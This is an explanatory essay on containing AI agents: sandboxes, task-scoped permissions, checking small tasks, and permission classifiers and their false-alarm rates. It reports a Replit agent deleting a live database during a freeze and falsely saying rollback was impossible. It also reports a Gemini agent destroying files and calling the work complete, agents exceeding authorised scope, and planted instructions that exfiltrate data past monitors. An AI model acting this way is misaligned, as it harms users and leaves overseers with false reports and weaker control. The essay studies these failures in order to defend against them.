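| Virtual machine on the user's machine (Claude Cowork) | The folders the user has shared | Starting a whole virtual machine; security software cannot see inside | Need not judge commands, but chooses which folders to share |

The chat product, claude.ai, uses a container to run code that Claude writes. The container is an isolated environment on Anthropic's servers that lasts for one session. The user's computer is never at risk, so the boundary mainly protects Anthropic's systems and keeps customers' data separate. Of the three designs, this one most limits the damage an agent can do, but the agent can't work on anything stored on the user's machine.

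A coding agent needs the developer's files, command line and network. Anthropic first relied on developers to approve each risky step, since most of them can read a command and tell what it does. When Anthropic added the process sandbox and let the agent act freely inside it, permission prompts fell by 84% in internal use. The figure comes from the company that makes the product, and it measures interruptions, not safety. Still, it suggests that a fixed boundary could allow most of the actions that developers had been asked to approve.

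The 16 remaining prompts can still lead to harm, because a privileged program outside Claude Code's sandbox can run a command without the sandbox's limits. A tired user or a persuasive planted instruction may cause it to do so.

Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic did not think it reasonable to ask them to judge commands. It therefore wanted a boundary with no exceptions, so it put the whole agent in a virtual machine. Credentials stay outside the virtual machine, and the user can share a folder as read-only or let the agent change files but not delete them. If the user shares a folder containing every company document, the possible damage is still large.

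Anthropic later loosened the design because any failure while the virtual machine was starting made the product unusable. It moved the program that runs the agent's loop outside the virtual machine and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic says this made little difference to security, because the virtual machine still controls what that code can reach. Isolation also kept out customers' security software. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it admits is not the same as live monitoring.

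Anthropic reports that the standard isolation tools held in all three products, and that the flaws appeared in parts its engineers had built around them. The filter that decided which network addresses Cowork could reach, for example, let data leave through an approved address. Outsiders also reported three cases in which Claude Code applied settings from a project folder before the user had agreed to trust the folder. Anthropic says the standard tools held up better because attackers have been testing them for much longer.

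This is one company's experience, but it's good practical advice. It does not meet Anderson's standard, because mainstream operating systems and virtual-machine software are too large for the complete analysis he wanted. Confidence in them therefore rests largely on the attacks they have survived.

### Permissions that change with the task

Whoever sets any of these boundaries must decide how much the agent can reach. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a code-hosting service. With a common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open bug reports in one repository, it needs two read-only tools. A token limited to those tools would be enough for that task, but not if the next task were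 to fix some code.

A fixed set of permissions broad enough for every task is broader than almost any single task needs. With a narrower set, the agent keeps stopping to ask for more, or an engineer has to keep adjusting the boundary. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but "high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring.

For decades, companies have given employees permissions by role because nobody could set up a person's access afresh for each task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents remove this obstacle. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out which permissions the task needs when assigning it. However capable the agent is, it cannot misuse a credential that the software never issues.

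Working out the right permissions for an agent is difficult. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) proposes a limit on the permissions for each role, a classifier that narrows them to the task, and a ban on dangerous combinations. Its researchers wrote 600 sample office tasks based on a detailed company policy and labelled each with the permissions it needed. While doing this, they found that the policy failed to authorise some realistic work.

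Even a perfect reading of the request may not be enough, because some details emerge only during the work. *Trident* (2026) considers an agent that must pay a bill whose payee is named only in an email. If the agent could write its own payment rule after reading the email, a fraudulent email could get any payee approved. Trident instead has a separate model choose a rule template before the agent reads anything. The template might allow one payment to a supplier already on file, with the name supplied later. If the user has said "at most $2,500", the model can lower the template's limit to match, but it can't write new templates or widen existing ones.

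*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) also divides the work between a model and fixed rules. The model drafts permissions for the agent's current task, which are meant to expire when the task ends. A deterministic program, which always gives the same answer to the same input, validates them before any action takes effect.

In these designs, a model still helps decide what the agent may do, and it can get this wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a task's scope can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may contain requests beyond what the user intended. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to evaluate such systems, and says evaluations should count wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented.

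Saltzer and Schroeder saw in 1975 that changeable permissions would be a severe complication. To find out whether a user called O'Hara could ever read a file, they wrote, one must ask whether O'Hara has access now, could change who has access, could change who may make that change, and so on. The most damage an agent can do likewise depends on all the permissions it could obtain, which may be far more than it has now. Narrowing its permissions to the task reduces the average loss, but the worst case depends on the fixed limit on what it could obtain.

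Parkinson and colleagues try to limit how many of the permissions below that ceiling an agent can hold, and for how long. Their agent starts with a small baseline of permissions, and anything more draws on a budget that refills over time. Each extra permission expires after a set period, whether or not the agent cooperates. Read permission has a weight of 1, write permission 3, and admin permission 9. Each minute, the system deducts the total weight multiplied by 1/(1 − φ), where φ measures how close the session has come to a forbidden combination.

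The main forbidden combination is contact with untrusted material, access to sensitive data, and a way to send information out or change things outside. When an agent has one of the three, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. When it has two, the multiplier is 3. The system refuses the third at any price. Giving up a permission does not reset the count, because the agent may remember what it has read.

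In the worked example, an agent must repair a public project after reading public bug reports, which count as untrusted. Permission to read the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public project can send information out, so permission to read and write uses (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes and then adds write access for six more uses 93 units, including extra units for the repeated request, while one that takes both permissions at the start and keeps them for 20 minutes uses 240.

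The budget in the example holds 600 units and refills at five a minute, so an agent can use at most 900 in any hour unless the owner approves more. Write access to a repository uses at least three units a minute. So whatever the agent does, it can't hold extra write access to more than five repositories on average over that hour.

Parkinson and colleagues also simulate a planted instruction that tells the agent to collect private code and publish it. The budget let the agent hold eight private repositories for 11 to 18 minutes each, but the ban on combining access to private code with publishing stopped it from publishing anything. The same ban would obstruct a developer who had a legitimate reason to move private code into a public project, unless the owner approved an exception.

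The simulation used parameters chosen for illustration, and it is still unknown whether real agents would respond to the prices. The guarantees also depend on complete mediation, meaning that every route by which the agent can act goes through the system that issues permissions. They limit how long the agent holds a permission, but a leak can take only seconds. For irreversible actions, Parkinson and colleagues recommend an outright ban or approval for each use.

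*Kairos* (2026) instead proposes postponing the decision to allow or block an agent's actions. Nobody can specify in advance everything a user intends, so a monitor that must decide on each action immediately will sometimes block legitimate work or let an attack through. Kairos lets the agent make its changes in a staging area and decides later whether to apply them. A message to an outsider takes effect as soon as it is sent, so the system has to hold it back, and an agent that needs the reply to continue has to wait.

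## How small a task must be for checking to mean something

Matching an agent's permissions to its task protects a company only if the task is limited. If the shop tells its agent to "sort out the payment system", the agent will need access to nearly everything, and whoever reviews the result will have to check weeks of changes at once. Engineers therefore advise giving agents small tasks. But a task that is small in one respect can be large in another, and so can still do great damage.

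### Four ways for a task to be small

A task can be small in the number of steps it takes, the authority it requires, the effort of checking its result, or the effort of undoing it. Each affects a different part of the expected loss. More steps give the agent more chances to commit a fault, and more authority lets a fault do more damage. If the result is easy to check, checking will catch more faults, and if it is easy to undo, a caught fault will cause a smaller loss.

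| Task | Steps | Authority | Checking the result | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change one line of payment code | Very few | Every future payment | Easy to read, hard to foresee the effects | A minute for the code, weeks for the refunds |
| Crop 20,000 product photos | Very many | One folder of copies | A glance at each photo | Delete the copies |
| Summarise a 90-page contract | Few | Read access to one file | Someone must read the contract | Easy until somebody acts on the summary |
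| Email every customer | One | The whole mailing list | Easy before sending | Impossible |

Suppose the one line of payment code sets how long the software waits for the bank to reply before it resends a charge, and the agent shortens the wait from 30 seconds to 3. A reviewer can read the change in a moment, and the tests pass because the simulated bank replies instantly. On a busy Saturday, the real bank takes five seconds to reply, and the software charges thousands of customers twice.

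Cropping the photos takes thousands of times as many steps, yet the shop could let an agent do it with little worry. If the agent ruins 200 photos, an employee scrolling through the folder will notice, and the originals are still there.

The shop can often shrink a task in one respect without changing the others. For example, it could apply the new waiting time to one customer in a hundred for the first week. The change would be just as long and as hard to understand, but a mistake in it would harm far fewer people before somebody noticed.

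### How errors compound

The effect of the number of steps is the easiest to calculate. Suppose an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its errors are independent, and a single error spoils the result. The chance that it gets all 100 steps right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The shop can't make the model more reliable, but it can divide the work. Say it cuts the 100 steps into ten segments of ten and checks each segment before the next one begins. The check catches 90% of bad segments and never flags a good one, and the agent redoes any segment that the check flags. If g is the chance that an attempt at a segment is right, and d is the catch rate, the check accepts an attempt with probability

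A = g + (1 − g)(1 − d)

because it accepts every right attempt and misses a share 1 − d of the wrong ones. An accepted segment is therefore right with probability g/A, and the agent needs 1/A attempts on average.

Here g is 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, so A is 0.914. An accepted segment is right 98.95% of the time, so all ten segments are right about 90% of the time. The agent performs about 109 steps on average, only nine more than without retries.

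If the shop instead applies the same check only to the finished work, g is 0.366 and A is 0.429. The accepted result is right about 85% of the time, and the agent performs about 233 steps because it usually has to redo the whole job at least once.

| When the shop checks | Chance the accepted result is right | Average steps performed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 37% | 100 |
| Once, at the end | 85% | 233 |
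| After every ten steps | 90% | 109 |
| After every step | 90% | 101 |

The figure of 85% overstates how well a check at the end works, because it assumes that a reviewer catches 90% of bad results however long they are. Long work is harder to check because the reviewer has more places to look for faults, has more to keep in mind, and loses attention. If the reviewer caught only 50% of bad results from the full 100 steps, an accepted result would be right 54% of the time.

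Checking after every step instead of every ten barely improves the result, so more frequent checking alone doesn't justify cutting work as finely as possible. Smaller pieces help mainly when they let the reviewer catch a larger share of the faults.

On longer jobs, a single check at the end is nearly worthless. An agent with the same reliability almost never gets 1,000 steps right, so almost every result the check accepts is wrong, and only about 1 in 2,300 is right. Checking every ten steps raises the chance that an accepted result is right to 35%, which is still poor, because the small chance of missing an error in each segment adds up over 100 segments. To get back to 90%, the shop would need a check that catches 99% of bad segments.

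All of this assumes that the shop can discard a bad attempt with no lasting effects and that each retry is independent of the last. If the agent misread the request the first time, it may well misread it again. When an agent always fails at a piece, a check that catches 90% of bad attempts will let one through after ten tries on average. The shop should therefore cap retries and then hand the piece to a person.

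### How success falls with the length of a task

Real tasks don't divide neatly into steps. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Agents that succeed usually finish several times faster than people, so the horizon measures the difficulty of the task rather than how long the agent works.

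The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has a constant hazard, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute a human would need for the task. This simple rule roughly fitted METR's early data. If it holds, the success rate decays exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent that succeeds at half of one-day tasks would succeed at only a quarter of two-day tasks.

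If T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, the horizon for any other success rate p is T₅₀ · ln(p)/ln(0.5). This gives about a third of T₅₀ for 80% success, a seventh for 90% and a seventieth for 99%. The best model in the early data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, about a quarter as long.

Ord suggested that long tasks are chains of subtasks, that failing any one of them can mean failing the whole task, and that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to do better. They succeeded at about 50% of tasks that took an hour and a half. If their risk of failure per hour were constant, their success rate would be near 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord cautioned that this might only reflect a mixture of stronger and weaker people.

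In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard. A reanalysis of METR's data had used a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, in which the hazard falls as a task goes on if the parameter k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The estimate of k was below 1 for every AI model and near 0.6 for most. Ord took this as evidence that the hazard falls in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

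If so, dividing a task would make failure more likely, because every piece would begin with the riskiest stretch. With k at 0.6, cutting a task into ten equal pieces and starting afresh on each would multiply the total hazard by about 2.5. Without checks, an agent that completes the undivided task half the time would then succeed only 18% of the time.

But the same data are compatible with the opposite conclusion. Some tasks are harder per minute than others. Agents tend to fail the hard ones early, so the tasks still running later are mostly easy, and the average hazard appears to fall even if it is constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that curves like METR's cannot rule out even a hazard that rises within each task.

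Zhao also ran four experiments on two AI models, using an artificial task whose steps a program could check. In each experiment, asking for twice as many steps made the models less accurate on the same first steps. Longer lists in the prompt appeared to cause the largest part of the drop in accuracy, about half of it for one model. One artificial task isn't conclusive, but the results suggest that shorter tasks can make each step more reliable as well as easier to check.

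On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only on the tasks with mixed results. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's repeated runs in which 83% of the sets had runs that all succeeded or all failed. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%.

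### What a horizon of a working week means

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November and added much longer tasks. METR had warned that its previous tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

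That is a large advance on 59 minutes, but it doesn't mean the shop can safely hand over a week's work at a time. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon is 40 hours. With a constant hazard, it would succeed on 90% of tasks that take about six hours and 99% of tasks that take about 35 minutes. With a Weibull curve and k = 0.6, the 99% horizon shrinks to about two minutes.

Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's type of curve does, though both fit the data about equally well. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

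The 50% horizons are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates that a systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way but hardly change the doubling time. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

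The shop's own work may also be harder than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal work. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models, and 41 times as long as Google's. These are Naam's reconstructions rather than METR's measurements, but even a much smaller gap would matter to a company deciding how much to delegate.

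METR also deliberately leaves out work that is easy to divide. It counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already failed. A longer horizon therefore means that agents can finish larger pieces of work that is hard to split, but not that anyone can check those pieces.

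### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest demonstration of what dividing and checking can achieve. It presents a system called MAKER and tests it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models could usually manage five or six disks, but their success rate collapsed beyond that.

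MAKER gives every move to a separate agent. Each agent receives the general strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and replies with the next move and the resulting positions. The system collects several answers for each step and accepts one once it has three more votes than any other. It throws away answers that are very long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that these were often a sign of confused reasoning.

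If each answer is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, a vote that requires a lead of k picks the right answer with probability

1 / [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]

A single agent with an error rate of one in 1,000, roughly what the researchers measured for short answers, would have essentially no chance of getting a million moves right. Requiring a lead of three votes cuts the error rate to about one in a billion, so the whole solution comes out right 99.9% of the time. MAKER made no errors in the actual run, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap model.

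The vote lead that MAKER needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so very long jobs remain practical. The computation rises quickly with the size of each piece, because two long answers count as votes for the same thing only if they match exactly. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, with a 1% error rate per step and a target of 95% success, dividing the job into pieces of 100 steps would take about twice as much computation as dividing it into single steps, and pieces of 1,000 steps would take about 17,000 times as much.

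This puzzle is unusually easy to divide. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no agent had to work out how to solve the problem. A short list of disk positions is all the next agent needs to know. The steps are all alike, and the error rate stayed steady as the number of disks grew, so the researchers could measure it on a sample before paying for the full run. Each step also has one right answer under the strategy, so a program can count votes by looking for exact matches.

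The double-charging bug has none of these advantages. Nobody knows at the start where the cause is. An agent working on one part may need to know about the code, the database and how the bank behaves, and two good patches may share no lines. The shop could ask another model to judge whether two patches do the same thing, but then the vote would depend on that model's judgment.

Voting also works only if errors are sufficiently independent. When Meyerson and colleagues ran their chosen model twice on 10,000 sampled steps, no step went wrong both times. But one step in the full run needed 18 rounds of voting, for no obvious reason. If the model had been more likely to choose the wrong move than the right one on that step, more votes would have made the wrong move more likely to win. Similarly, agents that all misunderstand the shop's refund policy in the same way will agree on the wrong refund.

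Meyerson and colleagues say that MAKER tests only the ability to carry out a plan, not the insight needed to devise one. They have begun to extend it with agents that propose ways to split a problem and other agents that vote on the proposals, with promising results on multiplying large numbers. They leave open whether some important problems have no such split, or none that anyone could feasibly find.

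### When checking a piece is informative

Small scope makes a check meaningful only if several other conditions hold. One is that the specification is complete, so that any result that meets it is one the shop wants. An agent told to "stop the double charges" could turn off charges altogether and still pass a test that looked only for double charges. METR found that agents' measured performance drops substantially when their work is scored as a whole instead of by an automatic test, so some work that passes automatic tests is evidently not good enough to use.

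A check should also take less effort than the work itself. It takes seconds to see that a photo is badly cropped, but someone who checks a contract summary properly has to read the contract, and could have written the summary with about as much effort. Brooker makes the related point that only experts can use agents whose defects are rare but serious, because debugging the software often requires much more understanding than building it did.

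MAKER is a partial exception. It collected at least three answers for every move, so it spent more on checking than on doing the work once. This was worthwhile because each answer was cheap and one wrong move would have ruined the solution, but it would rarely be worthwhile with human checkers.

Some work has no easy check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful. A program could not have made that judgment, and even if the assignment had been broken into smaller pieces, researchers would still have had to decide whether the finished test was worth running.

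The fault must also be visible within the piece being checked. A checker can't tell that the shortened waiting time is wrong without knowing how slowly the real bank replies. Similarly, if one agent rewrites the shop's price list in cents and another writes code that reads the prices as dollars, each piece may pass its own check, but together they would charge customers a hundred times too much.

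This limits how finely the shop should divide its work. As the pieces shrink, more of the possible faults lie in how they fit together, and a reviewer who sees one piece at a time can't find those faults. MAKER avoided the problem because every agent passed on the complete state of the puzzle. The shop needs pieces small enough to review properly, but large enough that a reviewer can see what each one does to the payment system.

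Finally, the check must finish before the harm occurs. If a reviewer needs an hour and the payment code goes live in a minute, any fault will reach customers before the reviewer finds it. The shop can speed up the review by making the piece smaller. It can also delay the harm by holding each release until the review is finished, or by keeping deleted records for a month.

### Low stakes and bounded services

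The alignment researcher Paul Christiano generalized this last condition in *Low-Stakes Alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care instead about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. Overseers can then notice and correct bad behaviour before the bad decisions add up to much harm.

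Christiano introduced the condition to isolate part of the alignment problem. When stakes are low, developers still have to judge the system's decisions well and train it on those judgments, but they don't have to guarantee that it will never make a terrible decision, because the condition assumes that catastrophic mistakes can't happen. Someone still has to recognise bad decisions, so work isn't safe just because it is reversible.

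Writing product descriptions for the shop is low-stakes work, because an editor can read a sample each week and a few bad descriptions in the meantime will do little harm. Changing the live payment code has higher stakes. The shop can lower the stakes of some of its riskier work by capping refunds, keeping backups and releasing changes to a few customers at a time. But it has to consider the agent's decisions together, because every copy of the agent could issue the same wrong refund on the same afternoon, and the combined loss may be serious even if each refund is small.

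Eric Drexler, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed organising AI in general around limited tasks. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) describes AI services that deliver bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time. One service might translate a document and another might design a machine part. In this proposal, a large collection of services, including some that develop new services, could eventually do everything people want from a superintelligent AI without any single agent needing broad goals of its own.

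A bounded service suits checking because it ends with a result that someone can examine before anything else depends on it. Meyerson and colleagues make a similar case for dividing a task into tiny steps. They argue that an agent handling one step needs to see and affect very little, which makes it easier to confine and audit, and that small models can do most of the work. They also argue that many separate agents would find it harder to collude, but their experiment did not test this because the agents had no reason to collude on the puzzle.

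The essayist Gwern Branwen had already set out the main objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Branwen was replying to earlier proposals for AI that only gives advice or answers, but the argument also applies to Drexler's services. Branwen argued that a system that waits for a person to approve or carry out each action is slower and more expensive than one that acts for itself, so companies that use agents will outcompete those that don't. Branwen also argued that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to compute, which data to collect and which experiments to run will learn more than one that passively receives its inputs.

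The history of coding agents so far mostly supports Branwen. Developers got tired of approving each step, and Anthropic replaced many of the approvals with a sandbox and an automatic check. As agents become able to handle longer tasks, a company that stops its agent every ten minutes gives up more of what the agent could do.

But autonomy is the better choice only if the time it saves outweighs the extra faults it lets through. In the 100-step example, the agent that stopped for ten checks did less than half as much work as the one that ran straight to the end, but its result was more often right. Brooker expects defects to limit the market for agents more than lack of ability will. If so, competition will sometimes favour the company that divides its work and checks it, at least where the company itself pays for the faults.

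Competitive pressure for autonomy is likely to be strongest in work such as debugging or research, where nobody can write the specification in advance and the agent has to work out how to proceed. A bounded service can do little there until someone has decided what the pieces should be. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to let the agent work on its own, even though the faults in a long run of work may not show up in any one piece.

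## Detecting a fault in time to stop or undo it

Suppose the shop's agent is three hours into a job on the payment code when it deletes the records of several thousand duplicate charges, which the company needs for its refunds. To prevent lasting harm, the shop needs a rule that counts the deletion as a fault, a record of the deletion that the agent cannot alter, and someone or something to check that record. It also needs the power to stop the agent and enough time to do so. If each of these five were in place 90% of the time, independently of the others, the shop would have all five only 59% of the time.

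### A rule for what counts as a fault

Some faults break a rule that anyone could write down in advance, such as a ban on posting customer records on a public website. The deletion is harder to classify. The shop sometimes wants database records deleted, so whether this deletion was a fault depends on what someone had authorised.

The automatic check in Claude Code is a second model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Before the agent runs a risky command, the classifier compares it with more than 20 forbidden kinds of action, then with a short list of exceptions, and then with what the user asked for. Anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user approves it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete branches from the shared server.

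In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. One user had asked Claude to clean up a proposed set of changes, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's recorded history.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* that vague requests cause much of this trouble. They gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and recorded what each product's own permission checker decided. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions and blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised ones. There was no significant evidence that the checkers could tell the two apart.

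In 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the agent broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything its tools had returned. For instance, a user might ask the agent to delete old files without telling it to leave other people's files alone. Stronger checking models did no better in two of the three products. In the third, Claude Code, misses fell from ten out of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

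Yang and colleagues then added a statement to each request limiting the agent's changes to a particular environment, owner and project. When the checkers judged the same actions again, they missed between 8% and 26% of the out-of-scope ones and blocked only 2% or 3% of the authorised ones. A narrow scope makes abnormal actions easier to define, and so easier to detect. An agent told to "sort out the payment system" could have a good reason to do almost anything, but if an agent may delete only one employee's test files, a checker can verify that each file belongs to that employee.

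Real instructions will rarely work this well, because the added statements came from the answer key of a deliberately ambiguous benchmark and so left nothing out. A checker may not enforce even complete rules. The checker in OpenAI's Codex rated 30 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but only medium in risk, and it approved 16 of them, nearly always on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

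### A record the agent cannot alter

An agent's own account of its work is unreliable. In July 2025 the software entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit. The agent deleted the live database during a freeze, when it had been told to change nothing. It then told Lemkin that it could not roll the database back. He tried anyway, and the rollback worked, according to his posts quoted by LatestLY. Replit's documentation already stated that a rollback covers database changes, as The Stack pointed out.

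An agent can also lose track of what it has done. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, describes an agent running Google's Gemini that tried to create a folder and did not notice that the command had failed. It then moved a user's files one by one to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. When it found the original folder empty, it reported this stage of the work complete. Vanlightly doubts that such an agent should attempt its own recovery, since the mistaken understanding that led to the damage would also guide the repair.

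The record therefore has to come from outside the agent and cover every way the agent can act. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) could not rely on a command-line log alone, because coding agents also read and edit files through built-in tools that bypass the command line. They added a log of each agent's internal tool calls and compared the files before and after every run.

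Isolation can make it harder to keep such a record. Claude Cowork ran in a virtual machine that kept the agent away from the user's other files, but this also prevented customers' security software from inspecting the agent. That software monitors employees' computers for programs that behave suspiciously. From outside the virtual machine, it could detect only a single process, not what the agent was doing inside.

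A monitor at the virtual machine's boundary observes only what enters or leaves the machine. A monitor inside would observe more, but it would be less safe from the agent, which could tamper with it after gaining control of the machine.

Some faults also look normal in a complete log. Anthropic notes that if a planted instruction leads an agent to send data out through a permitted service, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. The company therefore prefers to inspect material before the agent reads it, although this slows the agent down.

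Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands. It withholds the agent's explanations, which might mislead the classifier into a bad decision, and the output of the agent's tools, which might contain planted instructions. But without tool output, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job the agent is cancelling, because a command to cancel job 4182 contains the job's number and not its owner. When Yang and colleagues stated the rules but withheld tool output, a set of checking models approved 60% of out-of-scope job cancellations, compared with 4% when tool output was included.

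Anthropic found the opposite in its own tests: adding the agent's messages and the tool output made the classifier worse. The two results may be compatible. In Yang and colleagues' tests, tool output reduced misses overall only when the request stated the rules, and most of the requests Anthropic's classifier receives probably don't state them.

### How often a flag is right

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and on 52 real actions it calls overeager, in which Claude was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised. The classifier caught about 83% of the overeager actions and blocked about 0.4% of the ordinary ones. With only 52 cases, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 70% and 91%.

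A false alarm rate of 0.4% sounds negligible, but it applies to a very large number of acceptable actions. If b is the base rate, d the catch rate and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are right is

b · d / [b · d + (1 − b) · f]

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 actions are overeager. The classifier flags 83 of them and about 400 of the 99,900 acceptable ones, so only about 17% of its flags are right. If only one of the 100,000 actions is overeager, the classifier still raises about 400 false alarms, and about 0.2% of its flags are right.

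*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about software that detects intruders in computer networks. Its example is a small office network that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. If the software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of the other records, about two thirds of its alarms would be right. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be right. Axelsson concludes that false alarms limit such systems more than missed intrusions do. Research on power stations and factories suggested that most operators no longer trust an alarm once half its alerts are false.

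Anthropic reduces false alarms by checking in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer. It catches about 93% of overeager actions but also flags 8.5% of ordinary ones. A slower stage then reasons about whatever the filter flagged and clears most of the false alarms, along with a few real faults. At Anthropic's measured rates, the share of flags that are right would be:

| Overeager actions | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
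|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 17% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% |

How much work a false alarm creates depends on whether a person or the agent handles it. If an employee spent five minutes on each flag, finding the 83 faults in the first example would take 40 hours. In the second example, the employee would spend 33 hours looking for a single fault. Anthropic's classifier blocks the action and tells the agent to find a safer way, so a false alarm usually leads to one retry. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 acceptable actions to reach 20 blocks through false alarms alone.

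When harmful actions are rare, automatic blocking therefore works much better than a monitor that reports to people. But each retry gives the agent another chance to get a harmful action past the check.

Nobody knows how often agents in general do more than the user asked, and the rate varies widely with the product and the instructions. Qu and colleagues built 500 scenarios that tempt an agent to overstep in this way. In a paired comparison on Claude Code, removing the statement of what the user had authorised raised the share of overeager runs from 0% to 17.1%. Across four products and six models, the rates ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, and they were lowest in a product that asks before continuing. The rates should be much lower in everyday work.

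Stating the scope clearly makes each flag more informative. Claude Code's checker originally flagged 33% of the out-of-scope actions and 42% of the authorised ones that Yang and colleagues recorded, so a flag was no evidence of a fault. Once the scope was explicit, it flagged 92% and 2% respectively. If one action in 100 were a fault, the share of flags that are correct would rise from under 1% to about 32%.

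The agents also behaved better. When Yang and colleagues reran all the tasks with the scope stated, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Every block in those runs was therefore a false alarm, although there were fewer of them.

Narrow tasks could also make it practical to flag anything unusual, rather than only known kinds of fault. This can catch faults that nobody foresaw, but the systems of this type that Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates at least ten times too high. It should work better on an agent whose normal behaviour is simple. An agent that crops photos has no reason to open a network connection, while one repairing the payment system may open dozens.

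### People who stop reading the requests

Before the classifier, Claude Code relied on its users to catch faults, and they approved about 93% of its permission requests. Anthropic attributes this partly to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of requests.

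Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic had an outside company recruit 1,053 professional testers for a coding exercise, without telling them what it was measuring. Once in each session, the software replaced an ordinary permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous requests that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

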